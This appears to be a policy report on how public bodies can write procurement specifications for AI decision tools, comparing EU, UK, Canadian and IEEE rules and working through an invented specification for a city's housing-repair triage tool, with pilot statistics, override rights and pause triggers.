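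Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from industry and concern that supporting guidance would not be ready. Parliament approved the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026. The Council approved them on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

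The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as benefit decisions, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendments also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to take measures that support their understanding. ByrneWallace Shields' *AI Act Amendments Approved* advises that organisations should still be able to show that they have trained the staff who buy AI.

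An office that buys a benefits tool in early 2027 can't yet rely on the high-risk duties, so it has to put them in the contract. It can do this by attaching the EU's model contractual clauses for AI purchases, which oblige the supplier to manage risks, document the system, build in human oversight and correct faults. A group of public buyers and other experts, with support from the European Commission, published the current version in March 2025, with a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The buyer describes the system's intended purpose in an annex, which is a natural place for the objective function.

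The clauses are optional, and they are not a complete contract because they leave out payment, acceptance, liability and intellectual property. A pilot-failure criterion would normally go in the acceptance terms, so a buyer that relies on the clauses alone will not have one. The buyer has to add its own term allowing it to refuse the system, and owe nothing more, if the pilot fails.

### British guidance and the comparison with the EU

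The UK government relies mainly on guidance, alongside general laws such as those on equality and data protection. Yorke, at University College London, compared 19 UK documents with 18 from the EU, all current in late October 2026. Both sets call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it and have people review its output where the stakes are high. The UK documents mostly make the public body that uses the tool responsible for checking it, while the EU documents place many testing duties on the provider.

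British buyers can largely set their own pass mark. The government's *AI Playbook* asks public bodies to identify objective measures but sets no common threshold. A cross-government testing framework gives an example in which reviewers should find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. That may be adequate for draft summaries that staff will correct, but it would allow nearly 200 bad decisions in every 1,000 fraud findings.

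Yorke found that the UK documents seldom specify what happens after a failed check. Guidance mentions pausing or stopping a tool, but binding rules do not. Breaking some duties has consequences, such as disciplinary action against staff at the Department for Work and Pensions or legal action under equality law, but a wrong output does not automatically trigger them. The EU documents are firmer. They require deployers to suspend a risky system and allow authorities to order its withdrawal. Each member state decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies.

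Some of this contrast comes from comparing guidance with legislation. The study covers formal requirements, not what public bodies do, and leaves out the member states' national guidance. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked each entry herself, but no second researcher coded them independently. Still, British buyers should not expect the guidance to explain what to do when a tool misses its target.

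An experiment in the same paper shows why a threshold needs careful wording. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older language model, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, and compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task. Accuracy against human coders ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up.

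Removing the questions on which the set-ups disagreed raised the main set-up's accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no label changed. A buyer who required 75 per cent accuracy in a pilot would reject the tool if it were tested on all the questions but accept it if it were tested on the smaller set. The pilot criterion should therefore state which cases the test includes and forbid dropping difficult ones afterwards.

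The amount of human review also depended on the set-up. Yorke tested a rule that staff review any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9 per cent of outputs under one set-up and 41.0 per cent under another, or roughly 11 questions compared with 490. How the software extracted the scores may explain part of the difference, and the experiment covered only one task and one model. But a contract that promises human review of "uncertain" outputs could mean almost no review or more than the staff can manage. A buyer can ask for the expected number of reviews per day and test it in the pilot.

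### IEEE 3119: a process for the buyer

IEEE 3119-2025 is a standard, written mainly for governments, for purchasing AI and automated decision systems and monitoring the contracts. The IEEE Standards Association's project description lists five stages: problem definition, planning, solicitation, critical evaluation of the products, and contract execution. The standard also covers systems that a government builds itself or with a company, so it would suit Amsterdam as well as a hospital buying from Epic.

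Two of the IEEE standard's five stages come before the solicitation, earlier than the Canadian and European deadlines. During problem definition, the buyer decides what it wants to solve and should ask whether it needs AI. During planning, it can decide whom to consult, which risks it will accept and who will be responsible. The standard favours a participatory approach, which for a welfare tool would mean involving benefit recipients before the buyer chooses a product.

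The project description gives impact assessments as an example of critical evaluation, which comes after the solicitation. A buyer should start its assessment earlier, during planning, and use the evaluation stage to check how each product performs.

The IEEE standard is voluntary, so a vendor has to cooperate only if the buyer puts the relevant steps in the solicitation and the contract. The text also costs money, which matters less to a large agency than to a small town, a small vendor or a resident checking whether the town followed it. No published evaluation seems to compare purchases made with and without the standard. For now, the standard's main attraction is that it prompts buyers to ask questions early, which the binding rules mostly do not do.

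### The six elements compared

The table separates binding duties from guidance. For IEEE 3119, it gives the stage at which a buyer could settle each element.

| | Canadian directive | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU model clauses | UK guidance | IEEE 3119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Binding on federal departments as internal policy | Law; most duties apply from December 2027 | Optional, binding once in a contract | Mostly advisory | Voluntary |
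| **Objective function** | Reasons for automation and expected performance | Provider states the intended purpose | Buyer describes the purpose in an annex | Buyer chooses objective measures | Problem definition |
| **Unacceptable outcome** | Questions about harm; no ceilings | Some uses banned; provider sets test thresholds | Supplier manages risks; buyer adds ceilings | Left to the buyer | Planning |
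| **Unsafe proxy metric** | Bias tests; no forbidden proxies | Data checks; no forbidden proxies | Data requirements; buyer adds prohibitions | Left to the buyer | Planning and evaluation |
| **Override authority** | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Provider builds in override; buyer gives staff authority | Supplier builds in oversight | Advice to test override and handover | Planning and contract |
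| **Pause trigger** | Monitoring; no threshold | Buyer must suspend a risky system; no threshold | Supplier corrects faults; buyer adds thresholds | Advice on pausing | Contract monitoring |
| **Pilot-failure criterion** | Live pilots covered; no failure rule | Provider's test thresholds; none for the buyer's pilot | Left to the rest of the contract | An illustrative pass mark; consequences seldom specified | Evaluation |

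Binding rules give the most support for defining override authority and the least for defining forbidden proxies. Existing duties might do little about proxies, as the American care algorithm shows. Its manufacturer could have chosen error in predicted cost as the metric, set a demanding threshold, met it and truthfully declared the result, and the tool would still have predicted the wrong thing.

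Lawmakers have a good reason to leave such choices open. Yorke draws on the theory of management-based regulation, in which the law requires organisations to develop their own controls because they know their work better than legislators do. For example, a sensible limit for missed sepsis cases doesn't help a benefits office set one for fraud. On this view, discretion is a problem only if nobody justifies how they used it. Yorke therefore proposes a short record of the intended use, the version tested, the cases left out, the person responsible and the events that require action.

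Her record is useful, but it describes a completed assessment. It would be more demanding if the buyer filled in the entries on use, responsibility and triggers before the solicitation and left only the results blank.

A buyer can also use the specification to make a vague legal duty precise. The AI Act requires the buyer to suspend a system when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, and two managers may disagree for months about whether it does. The specification could state that more than 6 wrongful fraud findings in a random sample of 300 always counts as such a reason. The head of the benefits office would then have to suspend the tool on the day the auditor reported the seventh, and could still suspend it earlier for any other serious reason.

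## A complete specification worked through for one purchase

Suppose a city's housing department receives 12,000 repair requests a year. About 2 per cent, or 240, involve a serious hazard such as exposed wiring or a ceiling about to fall. Clerks now decide who gets a visit first, and the department wants to buy software that ranks the requests. The city will not own the model, so it needs the supplier's agreement to test it, suspend its use or end the contract. The city and all the figures in its specification are invented, but the calculations about what a pilot can prove hold for any tool with the same number of cases.

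### The specimen

The department's solicitation could include this text:

*Definitions.* A serious hazard is a defect that a housing inspector who has not seen the tool's output expects to kill or hospitalise someone within 14 days unless it is repaired. The tool places every request in one of three bands: red (a visit within 24 hours), amber (within 5 working days) or green (within 20 working days). In any month it may place at most 15 per cent of requests in red and 35 per cent in amber. A miss is a serious hazard that the tool places in green.

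1. *Objective function.* The tool must reduce the weighted number of days that tenants in city-owned homes wait for a repair, measured over 12 months. Each day counts 100 for a serious hazard, 10 for an urgent defect and 1 for anything else. Requests still open at the end of the year count up to that date. The average per request must fall by at least 10 per cent, and the average wait for serious hazards must not rise. The director of housing reports both figures to the council by 31 January.
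2. *Unacceptable outcome.* The tool must not miss more than 1 per cent of serious hazards. The city auditor counts the misses and publishes the total within 10 working days of the end of each quarter. Until the count shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, clerks may use the tool only to bring a visit forward, never to delay one.
3. *Forbidden proxies.* The supplier must not train the tool to predict how often a tenant calls, what a repair costs or how urgent staff considered an earlier request. The city will not judge or pay the supplier by the number of closed requests. Among inspected green requests, average severity on the inspectors' ten-point scale must not differ by more than half a point between tenants over 70 and younger tenants, or between tenants who wrote in English and those who did not. The city's data analyst reports this comparison two weeks before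 the pilot, using past requests, and every quarter afterwards.
4. *Override authority.* Any repairs clerk may move a request to a higher band immediately. Only the duty inspector may approve a move to a lower one. Whoever makes the change records a reason before the end of the shift. Before launch and every January, the deputy director gives the clerks 100 closed requests, 40 of them with a band that is too low, and the clerks must correct at least 30 of the 40.
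5. *Pause trigger.* The head of repairs, or the duty manager outside office hours, must suspend the tool within two hours of learning that inspectors have confirmed two misses within 90 days, that a stored test request has received a new score without notice, or that the weekly share of red requests has left the range the analyst set from past variation. Clerks then use the manual checklist. The tool may restart once the director and the auditor have signed a statement of the cause and its correction.
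6. *Pilot-failure criterion.* During the pilot, the tool bands every new request, clerks decide without seeing its output, and an inspector visits every home. The tool passes if it misses none of the first 60 serious hazards, or only one of the first 93, and places more of them in red than the clerks do. If it has not passed after six months, it has failed. The director signs the result within 10 working days. After a failure, the city owes the supplier nothing more.

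Without the caps on red and amber, the tool could avoid every miss by marking all requests red. The pause trigger allows for some bad luck. A tool that misses exactly 1 per cent of hazards would have two or more misses in about one of every eight quarters, while a tool that misses 5 per cent would have them in about four of every five.

### What a three-month pilot can prove

If the tool's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean pilot, the city can rule out any rate that would have made such a result less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, and so

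p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the city, it works out as follows:

| Hazards seen, none missed | Requests needed on average | Time at 12,000 a year | Rules out miss rates above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,500 | 6 to 7 weeks | 10% |
| 60 | 3,000 | 3 months | 5% |
| 150 | 7,500 | 7½ months | 2% |
| 300 | 15,000 | 15 months | 1% |

A three-month pilot with no missed hazards is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 5 per cent, or about 12 missed hazards a year, while the ceiling in clause 2 allows two or three. The pilot is much more reliable for detecting a bad tool than for confirming a good one. A tool that misses 5 per cent of hazards has only a 5 per cent chance of catching all 60 in the pilot, but a tool with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent, the ceiling, has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one.

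For that reason, clause 6 does not reject a tool for a single miss. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a control catches at least 95 per cent of dangerous cases, a buyer needs 59 cases with no misses, 93 with one or 124 with two (Srivastava, 2026, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*). The city's rule uses the figure of 93. Giving the tool a second chance weakens the safety test slightly, because a tool that misses 5 per cent of hazards would now pass about 7 per cent of the time.

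The pilot should also run until the city has seen a set number of hazards, rather than for a set number of months. The city can expect 60 hazards in three months on average, but it has only about an even chance of seeing that many. Srivastava calculates that if 1 per cent of cases are dangerous, a buyer can expect 59 dangerous cases in 5,900 but needs 7,211 cases to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least 59. At the city's rate of 2 per cent, the equivalent is about 3,600 requests, which would take a little over three and a half months.

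### Reaching 300 hazards

The city's own archive is the quickest source of evidence. A shadow run on 15,000 closed requests would cover about 300 hazards, and the supplier could probably score the requests in a day. The city must limit each record to what the tenant first reported, because a later note such as "electrician made wiring safe" would reveal the answer. The supplier must not have trained the tool on these records. If a tenant moved out before anyone visited, the archive may list a real hazard as a routine request, so the tool would not be penalized for missing it.

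Staff can also write hazard reports and submit them to the tool. Writing three hundred would take perhaps a week. Srivastava cautions that planted cases like these measure how well a control handles the mix the testers chose, not how common real cases are or what they look like. For the same hazard, an inspector might write "suspected carbon monoxide from boiler", while a tenant might write that the heating gives her a headache.

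*Random inspection* of low-ranked requests finds hazards that neither the tool nor the clerks noticed, but it takes a large sample to show that few hazards remain. The city has about 1,500 green requests a quarter. If an inspector visits 300 of them at random and finds no hazard, the city can rule out 14 or more hidden hazards among the 1,500, but not a smaller number. Fourteen would be almost a quarter of all the hazards expected that quarter. To rule out three or more, the inspector would have to visit about 63 per cent of the green requests. Clause 6 therefore requires an inspector to visit every home during the pilot. Afterwards, 100 random visits a month are enough to reveal a gross failure, but they can't confirm a 1 per cent ceiling.

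A *staged launch* is the remedy that protects tenants best. After the pilot, clerks keep setting the bands and use the tool only to bring visits forward, as clause 2 requires, so it can't push anyone down the queue. The tool's band goes into the log each time. The city has 60 hazards from the pilot and needs another 240, so this stage lasts a year. Repair workers complete a hazard checklist at every green visit, so most missed hazards come to light within a month, although repair workers will overlook some that an inspector would catch.

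The supplier may object, correctly, that the city will save no clerks' time for at least 15 months. A city that needs the saving sooner could rely on the archive and accept weaker evidence. It should then acknowledge the weaker evidence in clause 2 by raising the ceiling it claims to have tested.

Even this schedule depends on the tool being very good. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the ceiling, would still have about a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of 300 hazards. After one miss, the city would need about 470 hazards for the same proof, which would take nearly two years.

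### Where the elements pull against each other

Clause 1 needs its last condition because the weighted total can meet the target even if the tenants in most danger wait longer. Suppose that the 240 serious hazards now wait 3 days on average, the 2,160 urgent defects wait 9 days and the 9,600 other requests wait 20 days. The weighted total is 72,000 + 194,400 + 192,000 = 458,400. If the tool cuts the wait for urgent defects to 6 days but lets serious hazards wait 3.5 days, the total falls by 11.5 per cent to 405,600, which is enough to meet the target. Clause 2 might not catch this, because a hazard in amber does not count as a miss.

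Overrides can hide the tool's errors during the pilot. Suppose that the tool places 6 of 60 hazards in green and alert clerks move 5 of them to red. A city that counted the final bands would find one miss, or 1.7 per cent, and would let the pilot continue, even though the tool's own miss rate is 10 per cent. The specimen avoids this by hiding the output from clerks during the pilot and, afterwards, logging the tool's band separately from the final one. Inspectors should not see the band either, since they may look harder for danger in a home that the tool has marked red.

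The supplier might also retrain the tool on clerks' overrides. The tool would then learn to predict how urgent staff considered a request, which clause 3 forbids. The supplier can retrain it on inspectors' findings instead.

The 300 hazards are evidence about only one version of the model. If the supplier issues a new version every quarter, no version will be tested on more than about 60 live hazards, and the city will never complete its 1 per cent proof. The city can ask the supplier to freeze the version until the count is complete, and then require the supplier to repeat the archive test on each new version before it goes live. Tenants may wait a year during a freeze for an improvement that already exists, so the contract should allow urgent corrections and restart the count after each one.

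Finally, requests the tool has already sorted stay in the queue after a pause. Green requests wait up to 20 working days, so about 460 of them could be outstanding when the head of repairs switches the tool off, and any of them might be a miss. Clerks should therefore reread them all. At three minutes each, this takes 23 hours, which the manual fallback has to include.

### Contract terms and internal rules

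Some of these provisions bind the supplier and some bind the city's own staff. The city should sort them before it issues the solicitation:

| Element | In the contract | In the city's internal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Supplier changes the weights only with written approval | Council approves the weights and reviews them yearly |
| Unacceptable outcome | Supplier provides every score and band | Auditor counts the misses; the budget covers 100 random inspections a month |
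| Forbidden proxies | Supplier names the prediction target and all inputs | Analyst compares the groups |
| Override authority | Clerks can change any band; the log keeps the original | No target for agreeing with the tool in pay, appraisal or discipline |
| Pause trigger | City may suspend at any time; fees stop after five days unless the city caused the fault | Named officers, deputies and a rehearsed fallback |
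| Pilot-failure criterion | Frozen version; exit without further payment | Director signs the result; nobody may extend the pilot beyond six months |

The contract should refer to offices, so that the city does not have to amend it whenever an employee leaves. The internal rules should name the people who hold those offices. Staff protection belongs almost entirely in the second column because the supplier does not employ the clerks.

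Existing model texts supply much of the first column. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI (‘MCC-AI-High-Risk’)* (2025) require the supplier to keep the automatic logs it controls for the whole contract and hand them over at the end. The Commission calls the clauses a working document, not its official position. The supplier must build in a way to stop the system safely and, if the buyer asks, test it in the buyer's environment. The buyer may audit once a year and after any substantial modification. It pays the auditor, and it pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time unless the audit reveals a breach. A buyer can also apply the clauses to an algorithm that doesn't legally count as AI, which would include software built on written rules.

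The clauses leave two gaps for this city. They let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the city has to write its 1 per cent ceiling into the annex on required accuracy. They also count a change as a substantial modification only if it alters the intended purpose, or if it was unplanned and affects compliance. A routine retraining that reorders half the queue might not qualify, so the city needs notice of every change, planned or not.

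The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide*, written for American criminal justice agencies, is stronger on updates. It calls for notice of any change, fresh validation afterwards and a right to refuse updates that alter the risk. It also recommends a right to terminate for convenience, poor performance or concerns about people's rights. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) adds subcontracting, record retention and help moving to a new supplier, and notes that a contract can't change the role the law assigns to each party. For the housing department, help with the move might mean 90 days of continued access and an export of all bands and overrides in a format another product can read.

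The city relies mostly on the officers named in its internal rules to suspend the system. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a comparison of legal powers to halt AI systems, reports that the EU AI Act gives the duty to suspend a risky system to the buyer's own assigned overseer rather than to a public authority.

### Rules for choosing a pilot

Srivastava's November 2026 paper is mainly about an earlier decision, whether a pilot should go ahead. Srivastava argues that organisations should approve an AI project only for a stated scope: what the system may do, how closely people review it, how many cases it handles and whom it affects. A buyer then screens that scope for risk, decides whether the experiment is worth its cost, and later authorises expansion only if the remaining risk is acceptable and there is evidence of a net benefit.

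The paper's refund example shows why volume belongs in the scope. One per cent of refund requests are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept losses of $300,000 a year. At the pilot's 300 cases a day, it would lose $219,000 a year with no controls, so the pilot passes. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, it would have to stop about 75 per cent of the unsafe requests, but its reviewers would stop only 31 per cent.

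The same reasoning applies to missed hazards. If A is the number of misses the city will accept in a year and H is the number of hazards, the share it has to catch is

d = 1 − A/H

If the city has 240 hazards a year (H) and allows 2.4 misses (A), the tool must catch 99 per cent of hazards. In a single district with 24 hazards a year, the same allowance would require it to catch only 90 per cent. Meeting the annual limit in a district pilot would therefore be almost no evidence that the tool could meet it across the whole city. The specimen avoids this problem by stating the ceiling on misses as a percentage.

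Srivastava would also ask what decision the pilot could change. In one of the paper's examples, the information from a $140,000 pilot appears to be worth $335,104. The framework still recommends redesigning the project first, because no pilot result could bring the risk of the planned version within the limit. Similarly, three months of clean results can justify the housing department using the tool to bring visits forward, but not letting it rank every request under a 1 per cent ceiling. If the department does not want the more modest use, it should not pay for a three-month pilot.

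Under one of the paper's rules, which is stricter than the specimen, evidence gathered while people review each case closely never counts towards a later stage with weaker review. Taken literally, the year in which clerks set every band would provide no evidence about full ranking. That seems too strict for the tool's error rate, which doesn't depend on what clerks do with the output. The rule makes sense for the clerks, who may stop reading requests carefully once the tool does the ranking. The city could therefore begin full ranking in one district and measure again how many hazards the clerks and the tool miss together. The paper limits increases in volume to sixfold, so that district would need at least 2,000 requests a year.

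Another of the framework's rules is more lenient and extends the pilot when the evidence is insufficient but nothing else has failed, as Amsterdam's team wanted to do with Smart Check. Clause 6 allows six months and then counts missing proof as failure.

All the business cases in the paper are synthetic, and Srivastava describes the thresholds as prototypes that need testing in real organisations. The accompanying software passes 279 tests, which show that the code follows the rules but don't measure whether the resulting purchases are good. The binomial counts are standard statistics and don't depend on the rest of the framework.

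### Proposed clauses for cities

Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, proposes contract terms for a different municipal use, AI that scores streets or generates images of public space. The proposal grew out of two projects with community organisations in Montréal. It divides a city's purchase into five phases, from defining the problem to maintenance, and gives each phase a decision gate and events that should stop the work. For example, the city would halt the purchase before signing any contract if residents had no way to challenge the system's results.

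Three of these ideas would improve the specimen. The first is a list of *disallowed uses*. Repair records show who complains often and whose flat is in poor condition, and the six clauses don't stop another department from using the scores in eviction cases. The city should add a sentence forbidding this.

The second is a standard memo for every pause. It records the trigger, the evidence with version numbers, the version the city will restore, the past outputs it must correct, the conditions for restarting and what the city will tell the public. The entry on past outputs would remind the head of repairs about the 460 waiting requests.

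The third is a standing group of residents that can recommend a pause. The specimen's triggers all depend on inspectors, clerks or software, but tenants may notice before any of them that their building always comes last. Mushkani lets this group make recommendations and leaves changes of scope to a council committee. *The urban right to AI*, a thesis by the same researcher, also proposes that the commissioning record name a municipal authority that can pause, revise or end the arrangement when a review fails its stated conditions.

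The proposed triggers, which include "complaint clusters indicating systematic harm" and error rates that are "unacceptable" for particular groups, contain no numbers. The housing department could define a cluster as three complaints from one building within 14 days about requests in green. Mushkani leaves open whether cities would use their pause powers and which clauses they could sustain. A deadline and a named officer make it more likely that a city would use those powers, but the specimen hasn't been tested in practice either.

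### What a small buyer must keep

The full specification is expensive to carry out. Inspecting the 1,500 green requests during a three-month pilot takes 1,125 hours at 45 minutes each, or about $56,000 at $50 an hour. The random inspections afterwards cost another $45,000 a year. A large city might accept these costs for a tool that affects thousands of tenants. A town with 1,200 requests a year probably could not afford them, and it would learn much less for its money because it sees only about 24 hazards a year, or 6 in three months. If the tool misses none of the 6, the town can rule out only miss rates above 39 per cent.

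A dozen such towns could pool their records and collect nearly 300 hazards in a year, as long as they use the same version of the tool and their housing is broadly similar. A town on its own can still test for gross errors. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that small, imperfect test sets are already useful early in development, when changes have large effects. The paper is mainly about language models and AI agents, but the same reasoning applies here. Sixty invented hazard reports are enough to expose a tool that ignores messages about damp near electrical sockets.

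The town can save most by restricting what the tool may do. If the tool can only bring visits forward, a miss leaves a tenant about where the manual process would have left her, and the town doesn't need to prove a 1 per cent miss rate. A shorter specification, also invented, could then fit on half a page:

*The tool's purpose is to get an inspector to serious hazards sooner. It may bring a visit forward but never delay one. It must not rank requests by how often a tenant calls or what earlier repairs cost. Any clerk may ignore it. The housing manager, or her deputy, switches it off the same day if an inspector finds a serious hazard that the tool placed in the lower half of the queue, and the clerk returns to the checklist. The supplier logs every ranking with its time and model version, gives 30 days' notice of any change, and hands over the records when the contract ends. If the tool places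 any of the town's 60 test hazards in the lower half, or brings forward no real hazard within three months, the housing manager ends the contract within 10 working days and the town pays nothing more.*

This version drops the weights, the comparison between groups and the statistical limits on red requests. The comparison is the most serious loss, because the tool could bring visits forward mainly for tenants who write fluent English and make everyone else wait longer. The manager could partly make up for it by reading the promoted requests once a month to check for this pattern.

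The Council on Criminal Justice asks for override, notice of changes and termination rights in every contract, but for pilot success criteria only when the risk is substantial. A small buyer should include pilot criteria anyway, since they take one sentence to write and are hard to add later. Under the Council's guide, vendors propose the success metrics, which helps a town without an analyst but lets the seller choose its own test. The European Commission's light clauses are for systems outside the high-risk category that could still endanger health, safety or rights, according to the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement*. They still cover logging, documentation and human oversight, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*.

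If even the half-page version is too much work, the town should reconsider the purchase. It receives about five repair requests each working day, and a clerk with a good checklist can read them all before the first inspector leaves the office.
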